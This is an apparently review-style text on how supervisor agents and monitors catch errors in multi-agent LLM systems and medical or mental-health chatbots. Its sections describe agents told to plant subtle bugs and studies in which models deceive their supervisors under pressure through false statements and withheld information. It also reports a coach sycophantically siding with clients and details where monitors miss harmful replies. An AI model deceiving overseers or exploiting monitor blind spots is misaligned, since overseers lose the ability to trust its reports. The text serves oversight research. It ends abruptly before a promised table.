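Groups of agents often have the information they need to catch an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, with no planted errors. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on this evidence in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. The study did not have people check these annotations, but most of the runs had an earlier human label for the step where the error began. The model's answer was within one step of that label in 59% of those runs.

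### Resetting the conversation when an agent is unsure

Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use an agent's uncertainty as a warning that the group is about to fail. They use "rogue" to mean an agent whose confusion could make the whole group fail, not a malicious one.

Their main test is a detective game called WhoDunitEnv. In the asymmetric version, an agent called Accuser knows what the culprit looks like, and an agent called Intel has descriptions of ten suspects. Accuser asks questions and can end the game at any time by accusing someone. One wrong answer from Intel can make Accuser rule out the real culprit. In the symmetric version, all agents can see the 20 suspects, but each starts with different facts about the culprit. Any of them can make the accusation.

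The monitor doesn't read the messages for meaning. It uses the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens wherever the agent writes a suspect's number, both in its reasoning and in its final choice. From these probabilities $P$, it computes the entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

$$H(P) = -\sum_{p \in P} p \log p.$$

Suppose there are four suspects. If the model gives one of them a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 (using natural logarithms). If it splits the probability equally between two suspects, the entropy is 0.69. If all four are equally likely, it is 1.39, the maximum for four options. The monitor takes the highest value in the turn, so a single point of high entropy in the agent's reasoning counts even if the entropy is low at the final choice.

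A small classifier then turns this value into an estimate of the group's chance of success. It also uses the number of turns so far and, in some versions, two other statistics that describe the shape of the distribution. Barbi and colleagues trained it on 210 games, labelled only by whether the group won, with a separate classifier for each role in the asymmetric game. A flag goes up when

$$P(\text{success}) < \tau.$$

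They chose the threshold $\tau$ on 90 other games. A threshold scored well on a lost game if it would have flagged at least one turn. It scored badly if it would have flagged none, or if it would have flagged any turn of a won game. In the asymmetric game, the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.36 to 0.55, depending on the model and the role. For example, with Qwen-2.5-72B as Accuser, the controller intervened when the estimated chance of winning fell below 51%.

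Such a flag doesn't include a reason, so the controller has no advice to pass on and resets the conversation instead. In WhoDunitEnv, nothing irreversible happens before the accusation, so the controller restarts the whole game with the same suspects and no earlier messages. In the other environment, GovSim, agents share a simulated stock of fish that doubles after each round, up to its original size. They can't put back fish they have caught, so the controller erases only the latest discussion, and the agents hold it again without knowing about the reset.

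The table shows the share of asymmetric games the group won. In the "random resets" column, the controller could reset each game once, at a moment chosen without looking at the agent's uncertainty.

| Model | No resets | Random resets | Monitor, one reset | Monitor, two resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 62.6% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.6% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 59.8% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 72.2% |

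The monitor's gain was much larger than the gain from random resets, so it didn't come only from having a second try. In the symmetric game, the gains from one reset were smaller, at 4.1 points for GPT-4o, 7.0 for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen, and a second reset didn't help further. Random resets accounted for more than half of Qwen's gain in that game. The largest gain in any version of the game was 17.4 points, with Llama, 14 suspects and two resets. Allowing one reset made asymmetric games take about 1.6 times as many turns on average.

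The evidence from GovSim is weaker. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the fish stock survived all 12 rounds in 11 of 20 games (55%) instead of 7 (35%), a difference that could easily be chance. With GPT-4o, the stock always survived, and the agents' efficiency in using it rose from 69.1% to 76.0%, but the margins of error again overlapped.

The controller's effect depends on what it resets. When it made only the flagged agent redo its step and left the shared messages in place, Qwen's success rate in the asymmetric game fell to 56.6%, below the rate with no intervention. This is probably because the agent was still working from the same misleading messages.

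Barbi and colleagues also read 50 cases in which the monitor raised a flag. In 48% of them, an agent had shared false information. In another 28%, an agent was repeating itself, had lost track of its role or had forgotten something it had been told. They found no clear problem in the remaining 24%. About 20% of games failed without any flag. An agent that is confidently wrong is hard for the monitor to catch, because its entropy is low.

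Starting over helps only if the second attempt can go differently. In WhoDunitEnv it can, because the agents' instructions are sound and the errors arise in conversation. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated the error.

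### The Inspector

A supervisor can also correct messages instead of starting over. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested this by planting faults in two ways. Their AutoTransform method rewrites one agent's role description so that the agent keeps doing its job but makes mistakes. Their AutoInject method leaves the agent unchanged and inserts errors into its messages before the other agents receive them. By default, it puts errors in 20% of the lines or sentences of every message from that agent. Each test had one faulty agent, and the other agents were not told about it.

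The researchers compared three group structures, using two existing systems for each. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, translating and judging texts, with scores out of 100.

| Structure | How messages flow | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent hands its work to the next | 23.7 |
| Flat | Agents discuss the work as equals | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others, who also talk to each other | 5.5 |

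Huang and colleagues suggest that hierarchies do best because the agent at the top sees several versions of the same answer. But they tested only two systems per structure, so the differences may partly reflect the particular systems. Faults near the top also did more harm than faults lower down. In MetaGPT, a simulated software company, the score for code was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer.

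The *Inspector* is an extra agent that intercepts every message between members, checks it and corrects any errors before delivery. Receivers see only the Inspector's version, much as agents under SupervisorAgent see only its rewritten versions of their observations. The researchers compared it with the *Challenger*, which extends the members' instructions so that they question what others send them, without adding an agent. The next table gives the share of coding problems solved by Self-collaboration, a linear group of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

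| Defence | No planted fault | Fault from AutoTransform | Fault from AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challenger | 74.6% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 76.4% | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 76.8% | 75.0% | 73.8% |

The paper's headline figure, that the defences regained up to 96.4% of the lost performance, refers to both of them together against AutoTransform:

$$\frac{75.0 - 43.3}{76.2 - 43.3} \approx 0.964.$$

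By the same calculation, the Inspector alone regained about 95% of the loss from AutoTransform and 76% of the loss from AutoInject. The Challenger did better against AutoInject, regaining 88%. A separate supervisor was therefore not always more useful than members who checked each other's work. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) notes that a central agent can support this kind of inspection but is also a single point of failure.

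McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, followed up this work with newer models and a linear group based on MetaGPT. They instructed the programmer to insert subtle bugs. In half of the tests, a reviewer at the end of the chain checked the code and, if it found a problem, sent a report to a "fixer" agent that could change it. The reviewer provides less supervision than the Inspector because it checks only once.

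With Qwen 3.5 27B in every role, sabotage cut the share of solved problems from 97.6% to 43.9%. With the reviewer and fixer, the group solved 97.0% despite the sabotage. Sabotage barely lowered the scores of the smallest models, largely because they already failed most of the problems. McAllister and colleagues conclude that linear groups may be fragile because they lack a correction step, not because they are linear. Their test used short programming exercises and models of at most 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether one review would be enough for a large code base.

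### A supervisor that loses trust

The Inspector looks for mistakes in the work, but an agent can also give a misleading account of what it has done. *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated workplace. A *performer* works through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, from market research to a launch plan. A supervisor, played by GPT-5-mini, reviews each attempt and sends feedback. After the run, an *auditor*, played by GPT-5, reads the whole record and judges whether the performer was deceptive in each exchange.

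The supervisor keeps three scores between −1 and 1, all starting at 0. *Trust* reflects how honest the performer seems, *satisfaction* reflects the quality of the current work, and *comfort* reflects how easy the performer is to work with. The supervisor updates all three after each attempt, and they affect the content and tone of its feedback. A task ends when satisfaction reaches 0.2 or after three attempts. The scores can move in opposite directions. In one run, trust rose slightly but comfort fell sharply after the performer admitted that it couldn't complete a task.

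Each task also has a 50% chance of an event that puts pressure on the performer. Events come in four levels. At the lowest level, part of a survey dataset might be missing, while at the critical level all the main research results might be lost.

The auditor looked for false statements, withheld information and evasive answers, and was told to count only cases with a plausible intent to mislead. Across 11 models, the share of exchanges it flagged ranged from 21.4% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 79.3% (DeepSeek V3-0324). It flagged false statements most often. To check the auditor, three human experts labelled 155 exchanges from 10 runs. Agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

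Deception generally rose with pressure in the two models that Xu and colleagues tested for this. For DeepSeek V3.1, the rate rose from 20.7% at the lowest pressure level to 35.6%, 38.0% and then 47.8% at the critical level. For GPT-4o, it rose from 45.8% to 58.2% and 64.7%, then dropped to 50.6%. The researchers link the drop to statements about honesty and reliability that GPT-4o made only under critical pressure. However, the standard errors for GPT-4o are as large as 15 percentage points, so the drop could also be due to chance.

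The supervisor tended to place less trust in models that the auditor flagged more often. The correlation between the published averages across the 11 models is about −0.8, but there were clear exceptions.

| Performer | Exchanges flagged by the auditor | Supervisor's average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.5% | −0.21 |
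| o3 | 41.4% | 0.30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 79.3% | −0.90 |

The supervisor gave o3 a higher trust score than Claude Sonnet 4, although the auditor flagged o3 almost twice as often. It gave gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1 about the same score, although gpt-oss-120b received more than twice as many flags. An operator who relied on the trust score alone would have misjudged these models.

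The overall correlation also comes partly from the study's design. The prompts for the supervisor and the auditor both define presenting outside information as the company's own data as deception, so a performer that did this would lose trust and be flagged for the same reason. The auditor could also read the supervisor's feedback, though it was instructed to judge independently.

Reading the whole record helped the auditor. Its rate for GPT-4o was 63.7% with the full history and 51.1% when it judged only the step right after each event. A supervisor that checks messages one at a time may therefore miss contradictions that develop over several exchanges. The experiment had no condition without a supervisor, so it can't show whether supervision made the performers more honest. In some of the published examples, the performer repeated a fault after the supervisor had pointed it out.

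All the performers date from 2024 or 2025. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine mostly newer models for the same three types of deception on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or cleaning up an inbox. The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 1.7%. These figures count whole runs, not exchanges, so they don't measure how much models' honesty has changed. Xu and colleagues found more deception in models that needed more exchanges, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent link between deception and the length of a run. Their test had no supervisor, but their judge could compare each report with a log of what the agent had done.

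### What planted faults cannot show

Researchers plant faults to make failures controllable and repeatable, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains. Planting faults also lets them calculate how much of the damage a supervisor repaired. But a planted error usually replaces something the model got right, and another copy of the model can often spot it. When the model makes an error on its own, the copy may be prone to the same error and miss it.

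The Inspector's results suggest that this matters. The Inspector repaired most of the planted damage but did almost nothing about the failures that were already there. With no planted fault, Self-collaboration failed 23.8% of the coding problems without the Inspector and 23.6% with it. Similarly, without sabotage, the fixer in McAllister and colleagues' study raised the score of Qwen 3.5 9B from 91.5% to 92.7% and did not change the 27B model's score.

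Tests with planted faults also can't measure a supervisor's precision in ordinary use, because precision depends on how common faults are, and in these tests the researchers set that rate. By default, AutoInject puts an error in every message from the faulty agent.

Natural faults also differ in kind from planted ones. In 42% of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the first fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, and in 26% it was something an agent had made up. In 34 of the runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed to the failure, whereas Huang and colleagues planted faults in one agent at a time. Monitored agents can also adapt their wording to a supervisor, but a program that inserts errors does not.

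In several of Huang and colleagues' tests, groups of agents scored higher with planted errors than without them. In one example, a second agent asked the first to correct an obvious planted bug, and the first agent fixed both that bug and an older one.

Nobody planted the faults in Barbi and colleagues' games, so the gains there are better evidence about natural errors, though only in games that the group can replay. For less artificial tasks, Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that an independent judge that read the ignored evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the failed runs. Their annotator reached this figure by reading the records, and nobody reran the tasks with such a judge. Catching the problem might not have been enough to fix it. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made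 a new plan that rested on the same mistaken belief.

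## Supervisors of medical and emotional-support conversations

A controller can rewind a coding agent's run, but it can't take back a message that someone has already read. If a medical chatbot tells a patient that chest pain is nothing to worry about, the patient may close the chat before a correction arrives two turns later. A supervisor can check each reply before it goes out, or it can let replies through and correct the ones that follow.

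Checking a reply before sending it makes the person wait longer. If the chatbot takes $t_{\text{reply}}$ to write the reply and the supervisor takes $t_{\text{check}}$ to read it, the person waits $t_{\text{reply}} + t_{\text{check}}$, plus the time for any rewriting. A supervisor can shorten the wait to $\max(t_{\text{reply}}, t_{\text{check}})$ by reading the person's message while the chatbot is still writing. It then makes its judgement without seeing the reply, so it can detect that someone is in danger, but not that the chatbot is about to write something harmful.

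### Guardrailed AMIE: checking every draft

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for diagnostic conversations by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that interviews patients but leaves all individual medical advice to a doctor, because individual diagnosis and treatment are regulated activities for licensed professionals. Individual medical advice here means a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a treatment, test or referral.

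One agent interviews the patient under instructions not to give advice. Vedadi and colleagues considered these instructions insufficient, because worried patients ask for a diagnosis and a model tuned to be helpful may give one. A separate guardrail agent therefore screens every draft before the patient sees it. If it finds advice, it rewrites the draft, making at most three attempts per turn to limit the delay.

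In one test conversation, an actor played a 47-year-old woman who had burning stomach pain, had lost weight, and had twice vomited something that looked like coffee grounds. Near the end, she asked whether it could be something serious like cancer. The paper gives only the reply she received, so this draft by the interviewing agent is invented: "Cancer is unlikely. This sounds more like an ulcer, and you should have an endoscopy."

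1. The guardrail agent reads the draft while the patient waits.
2. It compares the draft with the definition of medical advice. The remarks about cancer and an ulcer interpret her symptoms, so they count as a diagnosis. The endoscopy is a test recommended for her in particular. The guardrail agent flags the draft.
3. It rewrites the draft without the advice.
4. The patient receives the new version. In the real test, AMIE acknowledged her worry and wrote, "I can't provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities at this time." It added that a doctor would review the case and that she would receive instructions by email.

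The patient gets an answer after the interview. Another agent writes case notes and a message to the patient, and a doctor edits and approves both. In this case they named a peptic ulcer as the most likely cause, listed stomach cancer as less likely and recommended an endoscopy.

The example also shows a drawback of the rule. Vomit that looks like coffee grounds is a sign of bleeding, and a nurse might tell the patient to go to hospital at once. This advice would also be a tailored recommendation under the definition above, so a strict guardrail could remove it.

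To check the guardrail's judgement, Vedadi and colleagues had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. The students agreed with each other 80% of the time. The final labels came from the two who agreed most, and the guardrail's model matched these labels on 95.96% of turns. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers had used the same conversations to refine the guardrail's prompt. It also combines misses with false alarms. Even a 4% error rate adds up over a conversation of 13 turns, the average in this set. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be

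$$1 - 0.9596^{13} \approx 0.4.$$

In the main study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario with guardrailed AMIE, with an early-career primary care doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had the same instructions as AMIE not to give advice. A separate doctor then rated each conversation.

| Interviewer | Conversations without individual advice | Conversations that definitely contained it |
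|---|---|---|
| Guardrailed AMIE | 90.0% | 0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 5% |
| Primary care doctors | 71.7% | 15% |

The doctors' lower score is weak evidence about their usual work, because they normally give advice and had no training in withholding it. Only one person rated each conversation for advice, and the students' disagreements show how uncertain such ratings can be. More importantly, the study did not test AMIE without the guardrail agent, so it can't show how much the separate check added to the instructions the interviewing agent already had. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study and employs its authors.

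The overseeing doctor checks AMIE's work before the patient receives any advice. This review can happen hours later, so nobody has to wait in the chat, and it took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. But the doctors' edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios, and made it worse in 21.7%.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested another version of AMIE with 100 real patients of a Boston clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses. A doctor watched every chat live through screen sharing. The doctors were to stop a chat if they saw a risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the AI or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked.

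They stopped none of the chats. They made a remark to the patient three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also low-risk, since clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded mental-health complaints.

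### Polaris: specialists that inform the speaker

A phone call leaves less time for checking than a text chat. Polaris, a system from Hippocratic AI, talks to patients by voice about topics such as medication and follow-up care, but does not diagnose. In *Polaris*, Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024) describe a main model that talks to the patient and several specialist models that each follow one subject.

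The specialists read the call transcript and compare it with other information, such as the patient's prescriptions. If a patient reports taking two tablets a day and the prescription is for one, the medication specialist passes this to the main model, which can then raise it with the patient. Other specialists cover laboratory results, diet and hospital policies, and one decides when a human should take over. Most specialists change the conversation by adding facts to the main model's context, whereas AMIE's guardrail removes content from a finished draft.

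More than 1,100 nurses and 130 doctors, all licensed in the United States, posed as patients and rated Hippocratic AI's system. Overall, they rated it about as highly as human nurses on measures such as medical safety, patient education and bedside manner. The test used clinicians rather than simulated patients, but the company was testing its own product. The clinicians rated the system as a whole, so their scores don't show how much the specialist models contributed.

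The company's later paper, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), makes that comparison. It describes Polaris 4, which has more than thirty "supervisor models". Some guide the main model before it speaks, while others pause to verify something before a sensitive action. Speed remains a constraint, and the main model typically starts its reply after about 400 milliseconds. The table gives error rates on conversations with real people. The clinical rates come from audits of live patient calls.

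| Task | Main model alone | Full Polaris 4 system |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values and vital signs | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medications | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Escalation to a human | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Booking appointments | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Filling in forms | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Recognising medical speech | 7.3% | 7.3% |

These reductions are very large, but Hippocratic AI again measured its own product. The comparison may also overstate the specialists' benefit, because the company trained the original main model and specialists together, and a model trained to rely on specialists may do worse alone than one built to work alone. For escalation, the single error rate combines emergencies the system missed with calls it needlessly passed to a human.

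The last row shows that supervisors reading a transcript can inherit its mistakes. If the system transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, every specialist may reason about the wrong drug. The full system can ask patients to clarify, and errors in doing so fell from 7.8% to 2.0%.

### EmoAgent: advice for the next replies

Companion chatbots play characters, and users may discuss their feelings with them at length. Harm can come from a tone that builds up over many turns, and a supervisor can still correct the tone after a few replies have gone out. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built such a supervisor, EmoGuard, in *EmoAgent*.

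After every three turns, three EmoGuard components read the chat. One looks for signs of distress in the user, another looks for distorted thinking, and the third suggests how to steer the conversation. A fourth combines their findings into advice, which is added to the chatbot's context while it keeps playing its character. EmoGuard sends advice at every check, so it has no flag in the usual sense. In the published example, a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov keeps his manner but drops the dismissive language.

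Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard on simulated patients rather than real users. GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis and answered clinical questionnaires before and after chatting with characters from Character.AI. On the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 27, a rise of at least 5 points counts as clinically meaningful. The test used two combinations of character and conversation style that had produced high rates of such rises. With EmoGuard, the share of simulated patients with a meaningful rise fell from 9.4% to 0% for one combination and from 4.2% to 0% for the other.

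This is weak evidence that EmoGuard works. In the paper's first experiment, the same two combinations had rates of 29.2% and 8.3% without any supervisor, which is seven and two conversations out of 24 each. When the researchers reran the unsupervised chatbots as a baseline for EmoGuard, the rates had already fallen to 9.4% and 4.2%. Such a drop is expected when researchers select cases for their high rates, because luck has usually raised some of those rates. For Alex Volkov, the drop between the two unsupervised runs was about twice as large as the drop credited to EmoGuard.

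Another problem is that GPT-4o simulated the patients. Their scores for delusions got worse in more than 90% of unsupervised conversations, which may reflect the simulation more than how a person would react.

### How often supervisors miss a harmful reply

EmoAgent's test measured the simulated patients' scores, not whether the supervisor had noticed the right things. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) directly measured what its supervisor, SHIELD, flagged. SHIELD reads a user's message and the companion chatbot's reply, and adds a warning if, for example, the reply encourages emotional dependence, uses guilt to prolong the chat or discourages other relationships.

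The researchers tested SHIELD on 498 short exchanges in which chatbots answered synthetic user messages. One of the researchers, who had experience as a psychotherapist, labelled 64 exchanges as concerning. SHIELD flagged 38 of these (59.4%) and missed 26. It also flagged 22 of 433 acceptable exchanges (5.1%), so 63.3% of its flags were correct.

According to the paper, SHIELD reduced concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2% of exchanges. This calculation counts every flagged exchange as fixed, although no real user saw a warning. SHIELD missed fewer concerning exchanges but gave more needless warnings when its prompt fully defined each kind of problem (5.2% and 4.6% of all exchanges) than when the prompt only named the problems (9.0% and 2.4%). Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety filter, flagged none of the concerning exchanges, which suggests that a filter for openly harmful content is a poor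 substitute for a supervisor of emotional conversations.

A newer judge also missed many problems. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a model that rates chatbot replies for psychological safety and was corrected by psychologists. It missed about half of the replies that failed the safety criteria (335 of 652). Most of the misses (270) concerned boundaries, while 34 involved poor handling of a crisis. The paper points out that these 34 are only about 5% of all failures, but the miss rate for crises would be their share of the badly handled crises alone.

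### Missed crises and needless interruptions in deployed chatbots

The best measurements from real use come from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with users who had agreed to share their data for research. Ash has two layers of protection against suicide and self-harm. The first is the chatbot's own training to recognise risk and recommend a crisis line. The second is a classifier that reads the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies. Its fast first stage flags anything that might indicate risk, and a slower language model confirms or rejects the flag. A confirmed flag displays a banner with crisis resources and places the chatbot under closer monitoring for up to five turns.

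To find what the classifier had missed, the researchers ran another language model, the judge, four times on each conversation. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged and the classifier did not. In September, one flag in the four runs was enough for a review. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle, so in December the researchers required three flags.

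| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Real risk that the classifier had missed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of these, chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The table allows a rough estimate of the classifier's miss rate. Even if all 456 of its detections were correct, it missed

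$$\frac{80}{456 + 80} \approx 15\%$$

of the real cases among the conversations that the judge flagged. If some of those detections were false alarms, the share was higher. In nearly all the missed cases, the chatbot recommended crisis resources anyway. The three exceptions all involved self-injury.

The monitored chatbot can recognise a risk that its supervisor misses. In one of the missed cases, a user had agreed with the chatbot on a code of shapes and colours in which black meant intense thoughts of self-harm. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not react, but the chatbot understood and gave crisis resources.

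Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the judge or the classifier had found. Six contained real risk, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate from this that at most about 0.5% of all conversations contain a risk that goes unanswered. But only 1% of the sample contained any risk, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true miss rate of more than 40%. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI. Users who share their data may also differ from those who don't.

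Published figures on needless interruptions are harder to find. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers clients an AI coach between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes about 350,000 conversations with the coach over ten months. While the coach writes its reply, a separate safety model checks the client's message for signs of problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or domestic violence. If it finds none, the reply goes out. At a lower level of concern, the system asks whether the client is safe and offers resources. At a higher level, it pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether the client can use the coach again.

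Clinicians who reviewed some of the conversations found that the safety model was interrupting clients who described panic-like symptoms and sending them to crisis resources they did not need. After adjusting the thresholds, the company reported fewer needless interruptions and no loss in detecting real danger, but it gives no rate for either. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, and the other two have ties to the company.

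The reviewers also found a problem that the safety model does not check for. In conversations about conflicts with other people, the coach tended to side with the client, more so as the conversation went on. The fault was in the coach's replies, and the client's messages gave no sign of danger. Scult and colleagues traced the problem partly to how much earlier conversation was in the coach's context. After they shortened that history, the coach's scores for avoiding flattery improved.

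## How reliable the flags are

Researchers can test a supervisor's flags by giving it records of past runs whose outcomes they already know and counting how often it is right. Because the flags can't change these runs, the tests measure the quality of the flags separately from the quality of the advice that follows. Such tests take few resources, but their scores are easy to misread.

### Rare problems and repeated checks

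If only 2% of an agent's runs go wrong, a supervisor that catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones has a precision of about 27%. In 1,000 runs, it flags 18 of the 20 bad runs and 49 of the 980 good ones. In general, with $\pi$ for the share of runs that go wrong, $c$ for the share of bad runs the supervisor catches and $f$ for the share of good runs it flags,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

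When problems are rare, the false-alarm rate affects precision much more than the catch rate does. In this example, catching all 20 bad runs would raise precision to only 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

This problem often does not show up in test results because failures are common in the test data. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a detector on 165 customer-service runs, 144 of which had failed. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 63% of the failures, and 98% of its flags were right. They calculate that 25% of the same detector's flags would be right if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. They therefore recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace the review.

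False alarms also add up over repeated checks, as errors do over the turns of an AMIE conversation. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check of a good run, the chance of at least one in 50 independent checks is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over the whole run, each check would need a false-alarm rate of only about 0.1%. Real checks are correlated, since something that looks suspicious at step 20 will often still look suspicious at step 25. The 39% figure is therefore probably too high, but a developer has to measure the true figure on whole runs.

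### Scores that reflect the task

Reported AUROCs for monitors that predict whether an agent will fail are often between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can reach such scores by recognising hard tasks, without detecting that a particular run is going badly.

In one example, an agent attempts two Django issues ten times each, solving one issue nine times and the other once. A predictor that doesn't read the attempts gives each one a risk of 0.1 on the easy issue and 0.9 on the hard one. Pairing each of the ten failed attempts with each of the ten successful ones makes 100 pairs. The predictor gives the failed attempt the higher risk in 81 pairs, the lower risk in 1, and the same risk in the 18 pairs from the same issue. With ties counting half, its AUROC is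 0.90. But it gives all ten attempts at an issue the same score, so it can't help a controller decide which of them to interrupt.

The usual score pools runs of many tasks. It is a weighted average of two others:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{within}}$ is the score for pairs of failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model, $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the score for all other pairs of failed and successful runs, and $w$ is the share of pairs in the first group. With thousands of tasks, $w$ is tiny. It was below 0.07% in all the main datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, so the pooled score almost entirely reflected differences between tasks or models.

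They then calculated both scores for several predictors on datasets in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. One predictor was EarlyEval, a published system that predicts an agent's result early to make testing cheaper.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The task's usual failure rate, without the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
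| First 20 turns of the run | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| EarlyEval, before the agent acts | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval, at the end of the run | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

The first three rows come from about 80,000 coding runs by Llama 3 models, and the EarlyEval rows from about 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. On the Qwen runs, the researchers' own predictor did no better than chance among runs of the same task, from the second turn to the twentieth.

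Some published scores also depend on information a supervisor wouldn't have during a run. A test of a system called Automata used the first 25% of each run, but a supervisor can't tell where that point falls until the run is over. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues instead used a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run, Automata's AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

Bad runs become easier to recognise as they go on. Among Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures were also easier to recognise in weaker agents. Across 17 models, the score was 0.832 for the weakest. For the two strongest it was 0.444 and 0.490, which is no better than guessing. This is another reason to doubt that results with older agents carry over to the best current ones.

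Whether a low within-task score matters depends on what the controller does with the flags. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. With 2 million tokens, the program solved 162 tasks when it chose them by expected difficulty and token use, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. In a similar test with another model, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs did not improve results. Stopping runs early would have helped only with a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, while the early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. A supervisor that only gives hints could perhaps work with a lower AUROC, since a mistaken hint doesn't necessarily ruin the run.

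These predictors were mostly small statistical models that used features such as message lengths, errors and repeated actions. Unlike the supervisor in Cadence, none was a large language model prompted to read and criticise the run. Such a supervisor might well notice that a fix was in the wrong file even if it couldn't predict how the run would end.

### Hard task, weak agent or bad run

A flag is more useful if it also indicates why the run is likely to fail. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) points out that the right response depends on the cause. If the issue is too hard for most models, the controller should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over. Restarting the same model helps only if the model can solve the issue and this attempt happened to go wrong.

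Shi and Assunção trained predictors on the text of coding runs, without labeling which model had produced each run. Seven models had each attempted the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified once, so each pair of runs on the same issue compares two different models. The table gives AUROCs for runs still going after 20 steps, and the last two columns split the same-issue pairs by which model failed.

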